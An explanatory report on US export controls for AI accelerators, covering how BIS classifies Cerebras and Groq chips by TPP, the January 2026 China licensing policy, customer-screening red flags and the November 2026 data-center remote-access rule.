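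A wafer has an area of 46,225 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 4.3 in the CS-3 and 8.7 in the CS-4. Both are far below the H100's because much of the wafer holds memory, which takes up area but does no arithmetic. The low density doesn't help Cerebras, because density is irrelevant once TPP reaches 4,800. But it could affect which paragraph covers a small chip with a similar layout. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 4.3 would fall under paragraph b. Doubling its clock speed alone would move it to paragraph a.

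### A Groq inference chip

The choice of bit length can make a large difference. Groq rates its first-generation chip, which measures about 725 square millimeters, at up to 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 188 trillion at 16 bits.

750 × 8 = 6,000
188 × 16 = 3,008

If only its 16-bit performance counted, the chip would have a performance density of about 4.1 and fall under 3A090.b. But the higher result counts, so its TPP is 6,000 and it falls under 3A090.a. The chip has less than half the TPP of an H100, but a seller must treat the two the same way when deciding which entry applies.

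The maker does this arithmetic itself, and BIS has worried about designers understating the result to the factories that make their chips. Its warning sign for factories was a product with both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips found beside most AI processors. This warning sign was based on the usual GPU design and fit specialized accelerators poorly. Groq's first chip, with 26.8 billion transistors, and Cerebras's wafer, with four trillion, would not have met it because neither has high-bandwidth memory.

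Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless the factory can show otherwise, for example by relying on BIS's approval of the chip's designer. Until the end of 2026, designers based in Taiwan or a listed partner country can also qualify without applying, if they report certain information and have no parent in an arms-embargoed country. After that date they must have applied for approval, and they keep their status for only 180 days while BIS considers the application. The presumption applies to factories and packaging firms, not to machines already on sale, but a small accelerator maker that misses the deadline could have trouble getting its chips made.

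### The January 2026 policy on chips for China

A license requirement is not necessarily a ban. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send 3A090.a chips to China with a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau if the chip has:

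- a TPP below 21,000; and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

The applicant must also meet conditions on supply, customers, security and testing. BIS may still refuse the application. Applications for chips over either limit still face a presumption of denial.

DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory. It sits on chips separate from the processor, and bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between them each second. BIS named two GPUs that meet the limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS appears to have set the limits just above those figures.

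SRAM is memory built into the processor. It is faster than DRAM but takes up far more silicon per byte, so GPUs have only a little of it and keep the model in DRAM. Groq and Cerebras chips instead keep the model's data in SRAM while the model runs. BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth between the processor and DRAM chips, which excludes data moving within the processor. These chips therefore have a total DRAM bandwidth of zero, however fast their memory is.

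| | TPP | Counted DRAM bandwidth, GB/s | Speed of the memory holding the model, GB/s | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Groq, first generation | 6,000 | 0 | 80,000 | Case by case |
| Cerebras CS-3 wafer | about 200,000 | 0 | 21,600,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Cerebras CS-4 wafer | 400,000 | 0 | 43,200,000 | Presumption of denial |

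Cerebras machines can also draw data from separate DRAM units over a network. BIS leaves this traffic out of DRAM bandwidth if it already counts toward the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", which applicants must report but the policy does not limit. Counting all of it would not change the result, because the connections out of a CS-4 wafer carry 2.4 terabits per second (300 GB/s), less than a twentieth of the DRAM bandwidth limit.

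The CS-3 and CS-4 wafers still exceed the TPP limit of 21,000, by factors of about 10 and 19, because each wafer counts as one chip. If Cerebras could cut a CS-4 wafer into pieces the size of an H100, each piece would have a TPP of about 7,000 and SRAM with a bandwidth of about 760,000 GB/s. Each would pass both tests with more than 100 times the memory bandwidth that the policy allows for DRAM. The pieces would work together less well than the whole wafer because data would have to cross slower links between them.

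Groq's chip passes the bandwidth test by default and has less than a third of the permitted TPP, so a successor could do three times as much arithmetic and still qualify for case-by-case review. Chips of this type do need a license for China, and the policy's other conditions would apply, but neither performance limit restricts the feature that makes them attractive for inference.

### Which accelerators fall outside, and what an inference measure would count

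Wafer-scale systems and data-center inference chips such as Groq's fall well within 3A090.a and 4A090.a. Small inference chips for cameras, cars and factory machines are not covered. The Hailo-8, for example, performs 26 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 208. It would not be controlled at any performance density, because both paragraphs require a TPP of at least 1,600.

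Data-center chips with modest computing power but fast memory are harder cases. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400, just below the limit, and a performance density of about 2.9, so it fell outside both paragraphs. Yet its memory bandwidth was 4,000 GB/s, higher than the H100's 3,350. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, link speed or combination of the two. This instruction bound Nvidia but did not change the thresholds for other companies.

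Memory speed matters because of how a model writes. It produces text one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the parts of the model it needs. For a single user, this sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

If a model must read 20 gigabytes from memory for each token, an H200 can produce at most 240 tokens per second for one user, however fast it does arithmetic. TPP does not account for memory bandwidth, so it is a better guide to performance in training, and in the first stage of inference, when the processor reads the user's whole prompt at once, than in generating tokens.

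Adding SRAM to the bandwidth test would probably put the H200 over a limit that BIS set with the H200 in mind. GPUs also have SRAM, in caches that hold data briefly, and a large GPU's caches together probably move tens of thousands of GB/s. A workable rule would have to count only the memory that holds the model during use.

Bandwidth also overstates the speed of the fastest machines. By the formula, a CS-4 wafer could produce more than two million tokens per second for the same user, but Cerebras claims about 4,400 on a model it chose. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's latest GPU, Rubin, but at most 30 times the speed of GPUs for each user. Beyond a certain point, delays in the links between wafers and elsewhere limit the speed instead.

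Memory capacity is another constraint. A CS-4 wafer holds 44 gigabytes and Groq's first chip only 0.23. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so it would need about 300 Groq chips, plus more to hold the user's text. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and very long inputs, Xie and colleagues estimate a minimum of about 20 Cerebras systems, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They put the cost at more than $20 million. One fast chip is of little use by itself, so an inference measure should apply to the whole order or installation.

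Customers can also divide the work between different machines. Cerebras is working with AMD and Amazon on systems in which AMD's or Amazon's chips process the prompt and Cerebras's wafers generate the answer. The wafer in such a pair needs no DRAM of its own, and a test applied to each chip separately does not measure what the two can do together.

A measure for inference would therefore have to combine the speed and capacity of the memory that holds the model, the links between chips, and dense arithmetic for reading prompts. BIS could instead limit tokens per second for a standard model, which would cover all of these at once. But the result would depend on the software and on how many users share the machine, and a software update after delivery could push a lawful machine over the limit. TPP is practical because a seller can calculate it from a data sheet before shipping. For a check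 at the time of sale, total memory bandwidth and capacity across the order seem the better compromise, because the seller knows both in advance and the buyer cannot easily change either later.

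## What a seller must check before it ships

After a maker classifies its machine under 3A090 or 4A090, it must find out who is buying it, where it will go and what the buyer will do with it. The EAR leave most of this work to the exporter. BIS normally reviews a customer before shipment only if the exporter applies for a license, so a seller that wrongly decides it doesn't need one can ship without any government review of the sale.

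### An export sale from order to shipment

Suppose a maker of inference systems receives an order from a data-center company in Malaysia. The table lists the checks in their usual order, though the seller may do several at once and may have to revisit one because of what another finds.

| Step | Information used | Who supplies it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the machine | Dense speed, bit length, chip area | The maker's engineers | They use the sparse speed or the wrong bit length |
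| Check the destination | Delivery and installation addresses | The buyer | The machine moves on from a genuine first address |
| Screen the parties | Names, addresses and US blacklists | The buyer and the US government | A new company is on no list |
| Trace the ultimate parent | Share registers, location of head offices | The buyer, registries, data firms | Someone holds shares for a hidden owner |
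| Ask about end use | Line of business, planned work | The buyer | The answer is false, or the plan changes |
| Resolve red flags | Anything odd in the answers so far | The maker's staff | Staff who want the sale accept a weak explanation |
| Obtain written statements | Signed certificates | The buyer and the data center | The signatory lies or doesn't know |
| Apply for a license | The whole file, plus total TPP | The maker | BIS relies on facts that came from the buyer |
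| Keep records | The whole file | The maker | The file goes out of date |

The destination can determine whether the maker needs a license. BIS's data-center rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion there. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates, home of Cerebras's two main customers, also need a license unless the deal involves only certain preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight.

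The requirement for the five countries doesn't apply if the recipient or end user is headquartered in the United States or has its ultimate parent there. The maker must then report the sale by the first business day of the next month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. So for the Malaysian order, the maker has to find out who owns the buyer as well as check its address.

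The seller screens the parties by comparing their names and addresses with the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US blacklists, including BIS's Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list. The search is quick, but someone can get around it by founding a new company. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore also lists as a warning sign a customer address that is the same as, or similar to, a listed party's.

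### The "Know Your Customer" guidance

BIS's general advice on customers is in Supplement No. 3 to part 732 of the EAR. The exporter looks for red flags in the information it receives in the normal course of business. If it finds one, it has to ask questions and weigh the answers. If it still has doubts, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS, for example by applying for a license. Unless it finds a red flag or a specific rule requires it, the exporter has no duty to check whether the customer is telling the truth.

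This is more lenient than the January 2024 cloud proposal, because a seller that receives plausible answers can generally rely on them.

A seller can't protect itself by avoiding the answers to screening questions, which BIS calls "self-blinding". Ignoring a red flag also gives BIS evidence that the seller had reason to know of a violation, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out on Mondaq. New guidance can therefore affect a seller's liability even though it isn't a regulation. Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* argues that by publishing its 2025 guidance, BIS gave exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement where none would otherwise apply.

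A customer that turns down routine installation, training or maintenance is one of the older red flags. It is probably a stronger warning for a wafer-scale system than for a GPU server, because few outside engineers know how to install one. But a bank or defense laboratory may have good reasons to keep the maker's staff away from its data, so the maker has to judge whether the customer's explanation is convincing.

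### The red flags for advanced chips

In May 2025, BIS published 11 further red flags for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. They cover:

- customers that received no such chips before October 2022, or received many more afterwards;
- premises or businesses that do not fit the order, such as a home, a law office, a virtual office or a freight company;
- companies with little presence online, or with suspicious differences between the English and other versions of their website;
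- customers at or near the address of a blacklisted party;
- an unknown installation address, or a customer that will not disclose where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters;
- purchasers with an address in a country for which the chips need a license;
- data centers that cannot confirm they have the power, cooling and space to run the machines;
- cloud providers that cannot confirm that their users are not headquartered in China.

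The purchase-history flags are too broad to help much. No AI company founded in the past four years received advanced chips before October 2022, and most older companies have bought many more since. Nearly every promising customer for a maker of specialized accelerators would raise one flag or the other. If staff have to clear the same flag on every order, they'll probably come to treat it as a formality.

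The data-center flag is much more useful to these makers. A company set up only to pass machines on to others is unlikely to have a building with liquid cooling and enough power for a wafer-scale system, and the maker's engineers normally inspect the site anyway. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the data center or send an independent auditor. A visit exposes an empty office, but it does little to identify a real data center that plans to rent its machines to a company the seller could not lawfully supply.

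BIS also recommends checking when a new customer was incorporated and looking more closely at data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run about 8,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which equals only about 760 H100s. A seller that still screened sites using the 10-megawatt figure from 2025 would miss many that matter under the November 2026 rule.

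### Companies headquartered in restricted countries

A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and order machines in the subsidiary's name. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply such a subsidiary, wherever it is located. The requirement applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another US arms-embargoed country.

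Some exporters became unsure of this after BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide license rule of January 2025, which had absorbed the requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the agency was still enforcing the older requirement. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that this includes computers containing the chips, so a maker that sells only complete systems is not exempt.

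*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users. For the Malaysian order, the maker would have to trace the chain of owners up to the top company and find out where that company is headquartered. Many company registers show only the direct shareholders, so the maker may have to repeat the search in several countries, some of which don't open their registers to the public.

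The May 2026 guidance contains no test for "headquarters" or "ultimate parent". A company could have its registered office in Singapore while its directors work in Shenzhen. If three Chinese companies each own 30% of a buyer, they can control it together, but none is obviously its parent.

Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warns that BIS could enforce the requirement under strict liability, without having to prove that the exporter knew who owned the buyer. A seller could therefore be liable even if it researched carefully and still missed the buyer's parent company.

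In the November 2026 rule, BIS broadened the research it expects from chip exporters and data centers to include direct or indirect control as well as ownership. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also stated that the existing license requirement covers sales in which a restricted-country company is the purchaser, even indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data center's compute. A seller that traced the Malaysian buyer to a respectable Malaysian parent would also need to ask where the money came from and who would use most of the machines.

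BIS says the requirement has always had this meaning and tells companies that violated it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-center deals "contestable". Until a court or BIS resolves this, a cautious seller has reason to review its completed sales.

Control is harder to find than ownership because a company can exercise it through loans, contracts or a founder's personal ties. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) cites a CBS News report that Nvidia continued to sell its most advanced chips to companies that were American on paper but under Chinese control. If the report is right, a seller that checked only share registers would have cleared those buyers and treated them as exempt from the license requirement for the five new countries, which does not apply to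 US-headquartered companies.

### End-use statements, licenses and records

The seller should ask whether the buyer will use the machines itself, hold them in stock, resell them or rent them out. The answer can itself create a license requirement. Under BIS's 2025 guidance, an exporter may need a license if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train models for companies from restricted countries and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few buyers would admit to such a plan, so the seller mostly has to look for inconsistent answers. For example, a small property company that orders 20 inference systems for "internal research" should have to explain what it is researching.

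BIS suggests that the buyer put its answers in a signed certificate. This gives:

- the buyer's name, line of business and role in the sale;
- the delivery and installation addresses;
- the headquarters of the buyer and the end user, or of their ultimate parents;
- the planned use and, for a resale, the next customer's name and address;
- a promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same duties on to later recipients.

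A cloud provider would also attest that it does not let companies from restricted countries use the chips to train AI models. The data center would separately confirm that the end user may operate there and that the facility has the necessary power and cooling. BIS notes that a customer's refusal to make an attestation may be a red flag.

The certificate has some value, even though someone planning to divert a machine will probably sign whatever the maker asks. To complete it, a vague buyer has to commit to an address and a use that the maker can check. The buyer will also find it harder to claim later that it misunderstood the rules.

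If the sale needs a license, the seller submits the file to BIS, which consults other agencies. Those agencies may know things about the buyer that no company could find out, such as links to a foreign military. This information is probably the main thing a license review adds, since most of the other evidence comes from the seller's own file. A seller that doesn't need a license has to decide without it.

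Exporters generally keep their records for five years. For sales to foreign data centers, the November 2026 rule adds records of the data center's checks on its own customers, according to National Law Review. Complete records help an investigator who already suspects a diversion, but keeping them does not alert anyone that a diversion has happened.

### The January 2026 conditions for China

The January 2026 policy on chips for China sets the most detailed conditions for a sale. Groq's first chip meets the policy's performance limits, but Cerebras's wafers exceed them. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation itself does not include this limit, so it's unclear whether a newer inference chip could qualify.

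The policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial if a Chinese company orders the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore, or if a seller in another country wants to send them on to China. BIS will therefore consider a sale to a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai more favorably than a sale to that company's data center abroad.

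The table gives the main conditions. The consignee is the party that receives the shipment.

| Condition | What the applicant supplies | Could a small maker meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| US supply | Data showing that exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US users | Difficult if it has a backlog |
| Volume | Evidence that exports to China and Macau are at most 50% of US shipments, measured by TPP | Only after it has built up US sales |
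| Prohibited users | Confirmation that no military, weapons or blacklisted user will receive the chips or remote access | It can confirm this but not observe it |
| Consignee's screening | A description of how the consignee checks its own customers | Yes, if the consignee cooperates |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud users with links to China, Macau, Russia or five other countries | Only with the consignee's customer list |
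| Cloud services | Verification that the consignee will not pass trained models to undisclosed users or give prohibited users access to them | It can obtain a promise |
| Physical security | A description of security at the site | Yes, most easily if it installs the machines |
| Testing | Certification of each shipment by an independent US laboratory | Yes, but at a high cost per machine |

The supply condition could exclude a successful small maker. It covers delays to US orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, including those it does not plan to export. A company with more orders than it can fill would struggle to show that a Chinese order does not delay a US one. It would also have to show that its foundry, the factory that makes its chips, will not divert capacity from other US users. A small customer of a large foundry has no way to know how the foundry would otherwise use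 that capacity.

The 50% limit is simple to calculate for a single product:

maximum exports to China and Macau = 0.5 × shipments to US customers for use in the United States

A maker that has shipped 10,000 chips to US customers could export 5,000. If it had instead sold 4,000 and installed 6,000 in its own US cloud, it seems it could export only 2,000, because the rule counts chips "shipped to customers". This reading makes the limit stricter for makers that mainly rent out their hardware. The count also restarts at zero for each new product, which matters more to a company with one or two products than to Nvidia.

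The maker obtains a description of the consignee's screening procedures and sends it to BIS. A small maker with one Chinese customer might read the description more carefully than a large company with hundreds, but neither has to test the procedures. Any seller whose buyer rents out compute faces the problem of how to test them.

The list of remote users is a much greater burden on the buyer. A cloud provider in China would have to list nearly every customer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security includes inference among the services that the provider must control. The provider would be giving its customer list to a foreign government through a supplier. Nvidia may be able to insist on this because buyers badly want its chips, but a small maker with an unfamiliar product has less bargaining power. The list also covers only intended users, so customers who sign up later would not be on it.

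Physical security is easier to check. In its rule, BIS asks for a description of the security but sets no minimum standard. If a maker sends engineers to prepare the site, they can see the locks, cameras and access controls firsthand.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications, and it may test a sample from each batch. Nvidia can spread the cost of testing over thousands of identical chips, while a specialized maker might ship only a few dozen. The laboratory would also have to learn the specialized maker's unfamiliar hardware, and might rely on the maker's software and advice to do so. That reliance could weaken its independence even if it met every formal condition. BIS can also revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time,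 and a small maker may have trouble finding another laboratory with the right expertise.

Chips made abroad must first enter the United States for the test. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that a 25% duty took effect at the same time on chips such as the H200 and MI325X that pass through the country on their way to foreign customers. A maker of specialized accelerators would need to check whether the duty covers its product.

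BIS expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be realistic for filling out the form, but it can't include the time to obtain a customer list from a Chinese data center or arrange a laboratory test.

The conditions have not stopped large makers from getting approval. Kenyon reports that nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Both makers have export-licensing staff and large US sales, so their success is weak evidence that a specialized maker could qualify.

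### How much rests on the buyer's word

The laboratory test is the only January condition that requires evidence from someone with no stake in the sale, and it concerns the chip. The evidence about users comes from the buyer, either directly or through the seller. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications, but it doesn't specify how or how often.

None of the ordinary checks is fully reliable, and some are weaker than others. A seller can be fairly confident that the buyer exists, that it is not on a blacklist and that the data center is real. It can often identify the buyer's parent company, though less reliably when someone has tried to hide it. To judge what the buyer intends and who its future customers will be, the seller has little to go on besides the buyer's statements and its own sense of whether they are plausible.

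The checks therefore work better against some kinds of evasion than others. A shell company with a rented mailbox should fail several of them. An established data center that intends to serve local businesses should pass them all, but so would one that planned to accept a large Chinese customer six months later. BIS was concerned about the latter case when it wrote the November 2026 rule, and a better questionnaire would not solve the problem.

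### A single file and a continuing record

On the day of the sale, the seller of a large system may know more about its customer than a cloud host knows about its own. The seller may have visited the building, traced the owners and obtained signed statements, and the government may have reviewed the sale. A cloud host can accept a small customer based on a name, an email address and a means of payment. The host has the advantage in the following months, because it receives new evidence without having to ask for it.

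Suppose the Malaysian company passes every check in January and a Chinese company buys it in September. The seller's file still lists the old owner. A host renting machines to the same company might have noticed new administrators or a different payer and asked why.

A seller's information about its buyers becomes less reliable with time. If one buyer in ten changed its owner or its main customer each year, only about 59% of the seller's files would still be accurate after five years (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The true rate is unknown and probably varies widely among buyers. A university is unlikely to change hands, while a young data-center company may do so more than once.

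A seller can slow this decline without the buyer's help by checking its past customers against the blacklists each time the government updates them, and by searching company registers again once a year. For a maker with a few hundred machines in the field, this might take an employee a few weeks. These searches would find a new owner listed in a public register, but they would rarely find a new remote user, because data centers do not normally publish their customers' names.

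## Checking the buyer's own customers

When a data center rents out its accelerators, the maker may never hear of the customers who use them. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expected makers to find out something about these customers before shipping. The duty is in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS added in its data-center rule. BIS issued this as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS can still revise it after reading public comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

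### When a sale needs a license

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a license if all of the following are true:

- the item is a chip or computer under 3A090 or 4A090, a related ".z" item, or the software or technology for one;
- it is going to a data center outside the United States;
- the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies;
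- the supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

The restricted countries are Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies to data centers anywhere abroad, including those in allied countries where the sale would otherwise need no license. No license exceptions are available, but BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. BIS can also notify a company that a particular shipment needs a license.

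The maker has to ask about machines it did not sell, because the license requirement depends on the compute that the whole data center provides to restricted-country companies. If a maker sells two inference systems to an operator that already rents 800 Nvidia H100s to a Chinese company, the rule's wording could require the maker to get a license even if the operator wants the new systems for local customers.

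A foreign manufacturer might also build its own server around a US accelerator. The EAR normally don't apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled US parts. According to Holland & Knight, suppliers can't rely on this allowance if they have reason to know that someone will use the product in a way section 744.24 restricts.

### How much hardware exceeds the threshold

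The table shows how many units it takes to exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The Nvidia figures come from National Law Review, and the Cerebras and Groq figures are based on the hardware's dense speeds.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-4 system | 1,200,000 | 11 |
| Cerebras CS-3 system | about 200,000 | about 61 |
| Groq first-generation chip | 6,000 | 2,001 |
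| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Ten CS-4 systems come to exactly 12,000,000, which does not exceed the threshold. But the published speed of 25 petaflops per wafer is probably rounded, so Cerebras would need to use the exact figure for an order of that size.

The threshold is less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that a customer could have received each year without a license under the abandoned worldwide rule of January 2025. But the 2025 limit applied to everything a customer bought, while the new one counts only compute for restricted-country companies.

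The new threshold also measures capacity, with no limit on how long a customer uses it. Egan and Heim's scheme instead adds up the operations a customer performs. At 16 bits, the threshold allows the following over 90 days:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second
750,000 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fifth of the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the example 90-day training run on 10,000 chips. A Chinese company that stayed just under the threshold could still match that run, but it would need about 15 months at peak speed and longer in practice.

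The threshold counts capacity, so it applies to inference as well as training, and BIS says in the rule that it is concerned about both. The rule therefore covers a maker of inference chips, whereas Egan and Heim's proposal would not have covered most of that maker's customers.

Capacity is harder to count when customers share machines. If 20 CS-4 systems serve many customers and a Chinese company sends a tenth of the requests, the operator could argue that the company receives 2,400,000 TPP. BIS could reply that the company has access to all 20 systems, or 24,000,000 TPP. Under that reading, an inference service abroad might need a license for its first Chinese customer.

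Law firms also describe the total differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted-country companies receive, which suggests adding all the companies' access together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute for "a" restricted-country company, which suggests counting each company separately. A cautious seller would use the combined total.

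### Linked data centers

BIS also counts compute across linked data centers toward the threshold, so an operator can't avoid it simply by spreading machines over several buildings. Linked data centers are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if their only link is digital.

Suppose an operator has six CS-4 systems in Osaka and six in Tokyo, all rented to Chinese companies. If it runs them as one pool, they count as 14,400,000 TPP and exceed the threshold. If it runs the sites separately, each site counts as 7,200,000 TPP. A maker that supplies only the Osaka site would still need to ask about the systems in Tokyo.

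Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted-country companies from the rest. This could be a legitimate way to comply, but splitting compute could also be a way around the threshold. A Chinese company could rent ten CS-4 systems from each of several unconnected operators, much as some bank customers split deposits to stay under the reporting limit.

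This would be inconvenient for training, because the sites would have to exchange a great deal of data, and the connection might make them count as linked data centers. With inference, the company could simply send each request to whichever operator had room. The threshold therefore seems easier to evade for inference, which is the main use of many specialized accelerators.

### The records a seller must obtain

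If a seller claims it did not know about a restricted use, BIS expects it to have records of the data center's checks on its own customers. The records must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to prevent companies from using spinoffs and restructurings to avoid the rule.

If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. It could look for other evidence about the customers, apply for a license or drop the sale.

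The presumption is much stricter than BIS's general guidance, under which a seller that sees nothing suspicious has no duty to investigate. A data center could previously withhold its customer list from the maker, but if it does so now, the maker ships at its own risk.

The presumption works better against a reluctant operator than a dishonest one, which can supply neat customer records that leave out the Chinese tenant. An honest operator may also fail because it rents to a local cloud company that refuses to identify its own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

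A maker such as Cerebras also rents out its own machines, so an operator that gave it a customer list would be giving that list to a competitor. An independent auditor could inspect the list and report only the owners' countries and the TPP rented to each group. That would probably give the maker what it needs, but BIS would have to accept it as sufficient.

The January 2026 policy on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, also relies on the buyer's screening of its customers. But under that policy the seller applies for a license, so BIS can judge the buyer's procedures before anything ships. Under section 744.24, the seller may decide for itself that the records are good enough and that it doesn't need a license. If it sets the standard too low, it may find out only when BIS investigates.

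### Companies that train models for someone else

The threshold counts compute that a data center provides "to or for" restricted-country companies. The word "for" covers customers from other countries that do work on a Chinese company's behalf. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes customers that train AI models for a restricted-country company, take part in that training or provide models to the company.

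For example, a Singaporean AI developer might rent 15 CS-4 systems in Japan to train a model for a Chinese retailer. Even if nobody from the retailer logged in and the developer had no Chinese owners, the systems' 18,000,000 TPP would count as compute for the retailer and exceed the threshold.

The developer knows whom it is working for, but the data center knows only if it asks, and the seller has to get the answer from the data center. The seller's evidence may therefore depend on a statement by the developer, with which it has no contract.

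The inclusion of companies that provide models is especially broad. A developer might rent the same 15 systems to run a chatbot and sell access to thousands of businesses, a few with Chinese parents. Under a literal reading, all 15 systems could count as soon as the first business with a Chinese parent signs up. BIS probably doesn't intend this, but a seller would want a clearer rule before shipping.

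Because of the knowledge requirement, a seller doesn't have to identify every business that uses a chatbot, but it can't ignore facts that make a restricted use highly probable. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an intermediary provides access or trains models for a restricted company. The maker could ask the data center to put both questions to its largest customers.

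### Notice to the buyer and later changes of use

A maker that ships without a license must tell the buyer that using the machines for restricted computing later would require BIS's permission. It must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance. A maker can put both points in its sales contract at almost no cost. The notice makes it hard for the buyer to claim it didn't know the rules, though the maker learns nothing about the users from it.

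BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even though the machine doesn't move. The party that makes the change needs a license. That party is usually the data center's owner or operator, and Morrison Foerster points out that it may have had no part in the original sale. A company that buys a used machine therefore takes on the same duty.

This partly addresses the problem of outdated seller files. The maker can't see the new tenant, but the operator can, and BIS has made the operator responsible. The maker still has to update its own information before selling the operator another machine, because the new shipment is a separate transaction. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures can detect changes after delivery.

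BIS may struggle to enforce this duty against a foreign operator that never applies for a license. Its main leverage is the supply of future chips. BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and says it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or blacklisting of the companies involved. These threats should matter more to an operator that wants to keep buying US hardware than to one that already has all the machines it needs.

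### Recommender systems

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to rank, filter or suggest products and content for each person. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. To rely on the exception, a company must report the arrangement to BIS.

The system must be exclusively for recommendations and can't generate new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent a large cluster in Japan to choose which shoes to show a customer, but not to write their descriptions.

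Neither the maker nor the data center can easily verify this. The same accelerators may be able to run a recommender during the day and train a language model at night, and the data center often can't inspect what its customer runs. The exception will probably matter little for makers such as Cerebras and Groq, which mainly sell fast text generation, because a customer that claimed to need their machines only for recommendations would have to explain why it had chosen them.

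### Services that already existed

Many data centers were already renting compute to Chinese companies when the rule was published. Those that had provided a significant volume by then and want to continue must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that waits until February to apply may not get the license in time.

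Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says BIS has not made clear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. For example, an operator might have signed a contract in October for a service that starts in January, or it might have a longstanding customer that wants to double its capacity in December.

The legal basis is also unclear. WilmerHale observes that BIS requires these data centers to get a license without identifying the prohibition that the license would lift. A license usually permits a particular shipment or transfer, but here the machines are already in place and their use has not changed.

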